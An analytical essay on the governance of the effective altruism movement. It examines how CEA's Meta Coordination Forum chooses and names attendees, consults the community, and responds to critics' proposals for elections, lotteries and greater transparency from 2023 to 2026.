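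CEA said the 2023 meeting was not a decision-making body. It expected attendees to arrive and leave with many disagreements, and to change their plans only slightly. But the programme included a session to rank project proposals and agree who would take on the most promising. Nobody there could give orders, but if the heads of several organisations agree that one of them will take on a project, a newcomer with the same idea will probably find it harder to get money. CEA's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) went a little further, saying the next meeting would help about 40 people "align on strategies" for the community's biggest challenges.

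The attendees did not seem to think they were running the movement. A 2023 survey question asked them whether EA had a leadership vacuum that someone needed to fill, and they leaned towards agreeing, with an average of about 4.8 out of 7. Several complained that the question was badly worded, and at least one thought the vacuum existed but should stay unfilled.

### Can outsiders see the results or object?

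Before the 2023 forum, CEA invited anyone in the community to fill in a short survey and said the answers would help shape the discussions. When one commenter asked for more sustained dialogue between leaders and ordinary members, Ben West of CEA replied that its recent large projects had all involved interviews, surveys or both. Plant thought influence was a matter of degree, with people who fill in a form having less than people who take part in the conversation, and people with a vote having the most.

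It was harder for outsiders to see the results. CEA had promised to publish a list of projects that nobody had taken on, so that people who hadn't attended could pick them up. It published a long summary of the attendees' survey but later decided not to publish the project list. It said that its earlier write-ups had received little attention, it would have to check what each project's owner was happy to share, and the organisers were busy with another event. These are ordinary reasons, and probably its real ones. But the list would have given outsiders their best view of what the meeting had produced, and CEA could drop it without consulting anyone.

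People who dislike what the established organisations do can also compete with them, and MacAskill gave two examples. The founders of the Global Challenges Project set up their own organisation because they thought CEA was doing a poor job with some student groups. Probably Good began as a partial rival to 80,000 Hours, which encouraged it. Both cases are evidence against a closed circle, but both new organisations received money from Open Philanthropy. Critics can challenge CEA or 80,000 Hours in this way as long as the main funder agrees that the challenge is worth funding.

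### Would votes be better?

Critics propose two remedies for concentrated power, which are in tension: spreading it among more organisations and donors, and making whoever holds it answer to the members.

On balance, MacAskill favoured making EA more decentralised. He thought outsiders blamed EA as if it were a single organisation, even though it lacked the tight coordination of one. He wanted more large donors, more public figures and more independent organisations, and planned to leave the Effective Ventures board himself. He did not propose elections. He also doubted that anyone could fully remove the imbalance in funding, because wealth is so unevenly distributed that one or two donors will nearly always supply most of the money.

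The anonymous critics argued that groups make better decisions when they draw on many different people, and that members who only hear of a decision afterwards can't correct it in time. They proposed putting big strategic questions to polls or to assemblies chosen by lot, and letting members elect and recall the movement's leaders.

One objection is that donors' money does not belong to the community, so people who agree with a couple's ideas have no right to vote on how the couple gives away its fortune. Plant accepted this and proposed only that CEA become a society whose members pay a fee and elect its officers, much like the American Philosophical Association. Open Philanthropy would go on spending its money as it liked. He reasoned that the conferences and other services that nearly everyone in the movement uses should be accountable to their users.

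This avoids the property objection but raises others. Those whom EA is supposed to help are mostly very poor people, animals, or people not yet born, and none of them would be members. One commenter feared that members would vote in their own interest, and that those keenest to vote might know less about the movement's situation than full-time staff. Another pointed out that elected bodies have historically helped states to centralise, because people accept more from a government they have chosen. An elected CEA might have a stronger claim to lead the movement than the present one has.

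Collective control could also block unusual projects. A cause is often neglected because most people find it odd or unimportant, and a majority vote will tend to keep it neglected. James Herbert, co-director of the Dutch national organisation, supported more democracy but thought that under democratic rules the movement's turn from global poverty to longtermism would probably have taken much longer, or might never have happened. If longtermism is true, he wrote, that delay would have been a disaster. Someone who thinks the turn was a mistake will see the same delay as a reason to favour voting, so people's views on democracy in EA are hard to separate from their views on causes.

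EA Norway shows that elections are at least workable. Its members pay a yearly fee and elect the board at a general assembly, and the board sets the strategy and supervises the director. But according to a former director, the fees roughly covered the cost of the assembly, and most of the organisation's money came from a CEA grant. The board raised money from private donors for the director's salary, mainly to diversify its funding and to plan further ahead than CEA's grant periods allowed. With that money, EA Norway could also return the rest of the grant if it ever fell out with CEA and still have one employee. The two organisations disagreed, but never badly enough for EA Norway to want to return the grant.

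## What did CEA change, and which objections remained?

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) accepted much of the criticism, but it did not tell outsiders who attended until several years after it renamed the meeting. On its list of mistakes, CEA admits that its invitations had a longtermist skew up to 2019. It also writes that it should have stopped calling the meeting the "EA Leaders Forum" once attendees were no longer a representative group of leaders.

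CEA adds that the name matters less than the structure of the event. But the only remedies it lists are the new name, "Coordination Forum", and an effort to explain that the meeting is for building relationships and stimulating discussion rather than making decisions for the community. It reports no change to the invitations. The same list describes four other projects that neglected some causes, and CEA reports a substantive change to each. For example, after EA Global offered little on animal advocacy in 2015 and 2016, CEA hired a consultant from that field and later set up a panel of experts from different causes.

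CEA says it should either have made such projects representative or have told people that they weren't. For the forum it chose to tell people, which was enough by its own standard. This helps with the surveys, since the word "Leaders" had probably misled some readers, but it doesn't address the objection that a wider range of people should attend.

According to the EA Forum wiki entry, the new name was meant to emphasise "coordination and decision-making", but CEA wrote nearly the opposite in the list of mistakes that the entry cites.

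CEA last updated the list in January 2024 and says it no longer actively maintains it. The entry on the forum stops at 2021. In November 2022 Gideon Futerman was still asking why the attendees' names were secret, so for several years outsiders had no good way to tell whether the forum's attendees had changed as well as its name.

### What CEA published in 2023

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) became much more open in 2023. On 10 September, about two weeks before the meeting, it announced the event, named 31 of the 43 people it expected to attend and opened a survey to anyone in the community. It also told readers not to assume that private discussions would solve the movement's problems, and not to let the event slow their own projects.

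The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023), an index of what CEA released about the event, lists five published posts: the announcement and posts on the invitees' survey, the projects invitees had suggested, the community's answers and a survey of 19 AI safety experts. A sixth post, "Who owns the ball?", was the promised project list, which CEA dropped on 4 December. It would have covered the tasks and projects discussed in the closing session. Outsiders could therefore read the ideas invitees had before the meeting, but not find out which ones still needed someone to take them on.

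The community survey gave people who weren't invited some input, though not much. Invitees had received their questions in early August, while everyone else had one week in September. Only 36 people answered the community survey. In CEA's summary of it, the organiser Michel Justen said the results were probably unrepresentative and wished he had publicised the survey more widely, since CEA had shared it only in the announcement. The organisers sent invitees a summary shortly before the event.

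Several of the 36 wanted the meeting to discuss who oversees EA organisations, and whether Open Philanthropy was accountable to anyone. On average, respondents rated the statement that EA's leaders and organisations should be more transparent at 5.1 out of 7. People who volunteer for a survey like this are probably more interested in governance than most members, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion across the movement. Still, the survey presented the critics' main concerns to attendees before they met.

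### Who was missing from the list?

Several readers thanked CEA for publishing names, then looked for gaps in the attendee list. James Özden spotted only one attendee working mainly on animals. He named five organizations that do meta work for animal advocacy, including Animal Charity Evaluators and the EA Animal Welfare Fund, and asked whether Lewis Bollard was meant to represent them all.

Jonas Vollmer, who was on the list himself, replied that many AI safety organisers had not been invited either, which is decent evidence against a simple bias towards AI. He also said that attendees mostly worked across causes, but that fits poorly with CEA's announcement, which gave community building for existential risk as an example of the work it wanted attendees to represent. If organisers for that group of causes counted, it is hard to see why organisers for animal causes didn't.

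The argument about regional groups lasted longer. Max Dalton, who was advising the organisers, cited Anne Schulze as an attendee who did community building on the ground. James Herbert, of the Dutch national organisation, replied that Schulze co-directed Effektiv Spenden, a German donation organisation, and Dalton agreed that the example was ambiguous. Dalton then named Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had spent most of the previous two years organising at MIT and Harvard. But Jeyapragasan had focused more on AI safety, and agreed that this was quite different from running a city or national group.

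Caleb Parikh, another attendee, asked why people who had done such work in the past couldn't speak for it. A commenter named Rockwell, who ran a large regional organisation, answered that regional organisers constantly hear from members and compare notes with one another. In Rockwell's view, their thinking changes so quickly that only someone who had done the work in the past three to six months could represent it. That seems a bit strong, and if it were true, a yearly meeting would be a poor way to learn what they think. But nobody refuted the narrower claim that no one on the public list was currently running a regional group. Justen offered to pass a written account from Rockwell to the attendees, and the two continued the discussion in private.

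Herbert also objected that he knew of only two people on the list, Sjir Hoeijmakers and Jan Kulveit, with experience of building the community outside English-speaking countries, and nobody answered him. About 40 per cent of respondents to the 2022 EA Survey lived outside those countries.

### Elections and lots

Some commenters proposed other ways to choose attendees. Rockwell suggested that groups funded through CEA's Community Building Grants nominate at least one of their leaders. Herbert proposed that people with community-building grants elect one or two representatives, or that CEA pick them by lot. Nathan Young suggested inviting a few randomly chosen members to part of the event, but was "pretty uncertain" whether he endorsed the idea.

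These proposals are modest, since CEA would still have chosen nearly everyone else. Elected organisers would bring knowledge that CEA's staff might not know to look for, but they'd represent people who organise groups, and ordinary members may have other concerns. A lottery avoids that problem, but the people it selects need time. Herbert cited an OECD review of nearly 300 public deliberations, in which citizens who produced detailed recommendations needed at least four days on average. Randomly chosen members who attended part of a short meeting of professionals could give their impressions, but would have little chance to shape its conclusions.

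Voting might not have changed the list of attendees much. One reader complained that it included no forecasters, and said that under a transferable vote, his vote would go to Oliver Habryka, who was already attending.

The organisers didn't respond to the proposals for elections or lots, and CEA mentioned neither when it announced the next meeting.

### Did the 2024 list fill the gaps?

CEA filled some of the gaps in representation, at least on paper. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* lists Patrick Gruban among the attendees. A year earlier, he had written on behalf of EA Germany that running a national organisation might bring an additional perspective. It also lists Jessica McCurdy, apparently the "Jessica" whom Herbert had proposed as a voice for university groups. Bollard returned, and Karolina Sarek also attended. By 2025 she was running the Animal Welfare Fund, one of the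 bodies Özden had named.

CEA may have invited all of them for reasons other than the complaints. It was choosing people mainly for the brand and funding themes, and the list didn't include attendees' employers or why they were invited. McCurdy was leading CEA's groups team by March 2025, a job Rob Gledhill held when he attended in 2023, so she may have been invited as his replacement. Kulveit was not on the new list but Gruban was, so the number of people who clearly met Herbert's test for experience outside English-speaking countries probably stayed at two.

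The new list also drew a new objection from Chris Leong, who thought it odd to include Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Future Perfect, because taking part might undermine her reporting. Neel Nanda, another commenter, thought she would be useful, especially in discussions of the brand. Both could be right, since her knowledge of how EA looks from outside could help the meeting even if attending compromised her independence.

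### Should attendees be allowed to stay anonymous?

In 2023, 12 of the 43 expected attendees (28 per cent) kept their names off the list. In 2024, 8 of 39 (21 per cent) did. Guy Raveh objected both times, arguing that nobody should help to direct the movement "from the shadows", even if they would prefer to. He thought people who wanted influence should accept scrutiny or stay away.

Others thought the drawbacks of naming every attendee outweighed the benefits. Stephen Clare saw only small benefits, and thought attendees might have strong personal reasons for privacy. Another commenter, Vaidehi Agarwalla, guessed that most of the anonymous attendees were protecting their reputations after FTX, and that a public link to EA could make it harder for some of them to work with people outside the movement. Ollie Base, one of the 2024 organisers, said that some people with valuable input would refuse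 to come if CEA named them. He planned to make the case for being named to future invitees when they accepted.

Nanda argued that much of these people's influence came from what they did outside such meetings, so barring them would only mildly inconvenience them. He also asked which of the movement's recent scandals a list of names would have prevented. Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed that a list wouldn't have helped in most cases, but said it might if the movement promoted some lifestyle choice and the owner of the industry's biggest manufacturer turned out to have been attending its core events.

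That example shows that a list of names is useful for exposing conflicts of interest, but it can't reveal fraud or misconduct by people whose names everyone already knows. Nanda's argument is also in tension with Base's. If the meeting adds little to attendees' influence, people who insist on anonymity lose little by being excluded, but Base worried that excluding them would do the meeting a lot of harm. If the meeting depends on those people, outsiders have some reason to want to know who they are.

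Secrecy also hurt CEA's case. Herbert complained that group organisers were missing, but acknowledged that the 12 unnamed people might include perfect counterexamples. CEA could have settled this by publishing how many of the 12 did each kind of work, without naming anyone.

### Less consultation in 2024

CEA announced the 2024 meeting on 11 September, in the week it took place, and ran no open survey beforehand. The organisers promised to read comments but said they would be too busy to answer them during the event.

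The organisers' summary, *Meta Coordination Forum 2024*, was positive. Of the 39 attendees, 35 gave feedback, rating their likelihood of recommending the event at 8.94 out of 10 on average. More than 90 per cent said they understood EA's communications and funding better afterwards. The organisers also reported new funding leads for organisations and more willingness to speak publicly about EA, but did not say who had gained what.

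Indahouse, a commenter who had worked directly on causes for many years, objected that nearly everyone at the meeting seemed to do meta work, work for a large organisation such as Open Philanthropy or CEA, or both. Much of the movement's good, the commenter argued, came from people running health charities or working on biosecurity policy. The commenter compared the result to a pep talk for leaders and asked why CEA hadn't invited the community to suggest topics.

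Another reader replied that a meeting to coordinate meta work would naturally consist of people who do it. Indahouse answered that this depended on whether the event was for people who do meta work or about meta issues. If it was about issues such as the movement's reputation, people at a malaria charity have a stake too, because a damaged reputation affects their fundraising and hiring. CEA's own description of the event, which refers to a shared understanding of the community's biggest challenges, sounds more like a meeting about issues.

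Base defended the narrow focus because he thought concentrating on two problems had allowed more progress. He said that CEA's other events, including EA Global and the Summit on Existential Security, dealt more with direct work. He also said CEA had deliberately left out a public consultation because its staff and the attendees already spent a lot of time listening to the community, but he was "not confident" that this was the right decision. The same staff had run a consultation the year before and got 36 answers, which may have made another seem not worth the effort. Another consultation would still have taken little work and given critics less to complain about.

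Indahouse also wanted CEA to set objective goals in advance instead of relying on attendees' ratings. Base replied that CEA used similar measures at all its events and that many other industries did too. Ratings are a sensible way to find out whether guests thought the trip worthwhile, but they don't measure whether the movement was better off, which people who weren't invited would want to know.

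Another reader wanted detailed reports like those from 2023. Base pointed to a forthcoming attendee survey. Rethink Priorities published it on 29 January 2025, four months after the meeting and a day after Herbert asked where it was.

### What is public about 2025 and 2026

CEA seems to have published even less about the 2025 meeting. As of June 2026, the index of posts on the EA Forum website contained no announcement, attendee list, survey or summary for 2025, though it did contain six posts that began as memos for the meeting. Users maintain the index, so it may be incomplete, but it has entries of all these kinds for 2023 and 2024.

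| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance announcement | About two weeks before | Same week | None found |
| Attendees named | 31 of 43 expected | 31 of 39 | None found |
| Open community survey | 36 answers | None | None found |
| Attendee survey results | Published | Published | None found |
| Attendees' memos | Several | Several | Six |

The published memos support CEA's claim that attendees leave with plenty of disagreements. Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, argued that 80,000 Hours should keep teaching EA ideas while it focused on AI, and published other people's comments alongside the text. MacAskill, who had attended in 2024 when the brand was one of the two themes, attacked the movement's "PR mentality" since FTX in his memo. He asked what all the talk about improving the brand had achieved, and thought it had mainly weakened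 public discussion. But attendees decide whether to publish their memos, so outsiders see only the disagreements they are happy to have in public.

The June 2026 index listed no 2026 meeting, but CEA had announced the 2023 and 2024 meetings only in September, so this isn't evidence that it had stopped holding them.

### Representation in CEA's current strategy

CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026 doesn't cover who should attend the forum or how attendees should represent the movement. In *Stewardship*, Robinson and Howie (2025) wrote that CEA would take more responsibility for steering and coordinating EA, but denied that it owned the movement or wanted to be its only leader. They promised to keep asking the community for its views, but wrote that CEA exists "to serve the world, not the EA community" and would accept friction with members where it thought that did more good.

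In the strategy, Robinson and Howie reported that CEA had interviewed key stakeholders and held discussions about growth before and at the forum, and that "the consensus was that higher growth is good". CEA was citing the agreement of a group it had largely chosen itself as a reason for its main priority, although in 2023 it had reassured readers that the event was not meant to reach a consensus on a grand plan. Growth is a goal rather than a plan, and the forum was only one influence among several, since Robinson had also held more than 200 one-to-one meetings with members in over half a dozen countries. Nanda, who had seen little need for a full list of attendees, was surprised by the priority on growth and would have put more effort into governance and trust.

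In a comment on the strategy, an anonymous reader argued that CEA was repeating elsewhere its old mistakes about representation. CEA said that roughly half the cause-specific material it curated dealt with existential risk, 20 per cent with global development and 15 per cent with animal welfare. This balance reflected the views of CEA's staff, its funders and people who had thought a lot about comparing causes. The commenter objected less to the balance than to how hard it would be for a visitor to effectivealtruism.org, the movement's main introductory website, to discover it or the reasons for it. Angelina Li of CEA wrote in May 2025 that she had seen the comment and would be slow to reply, and the thread contains no fuller answer. CEA's progress report a year into the strategy covered growth, the brand, funding and staffing, but did not mention the Leaders Forum or the representation of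 causes.
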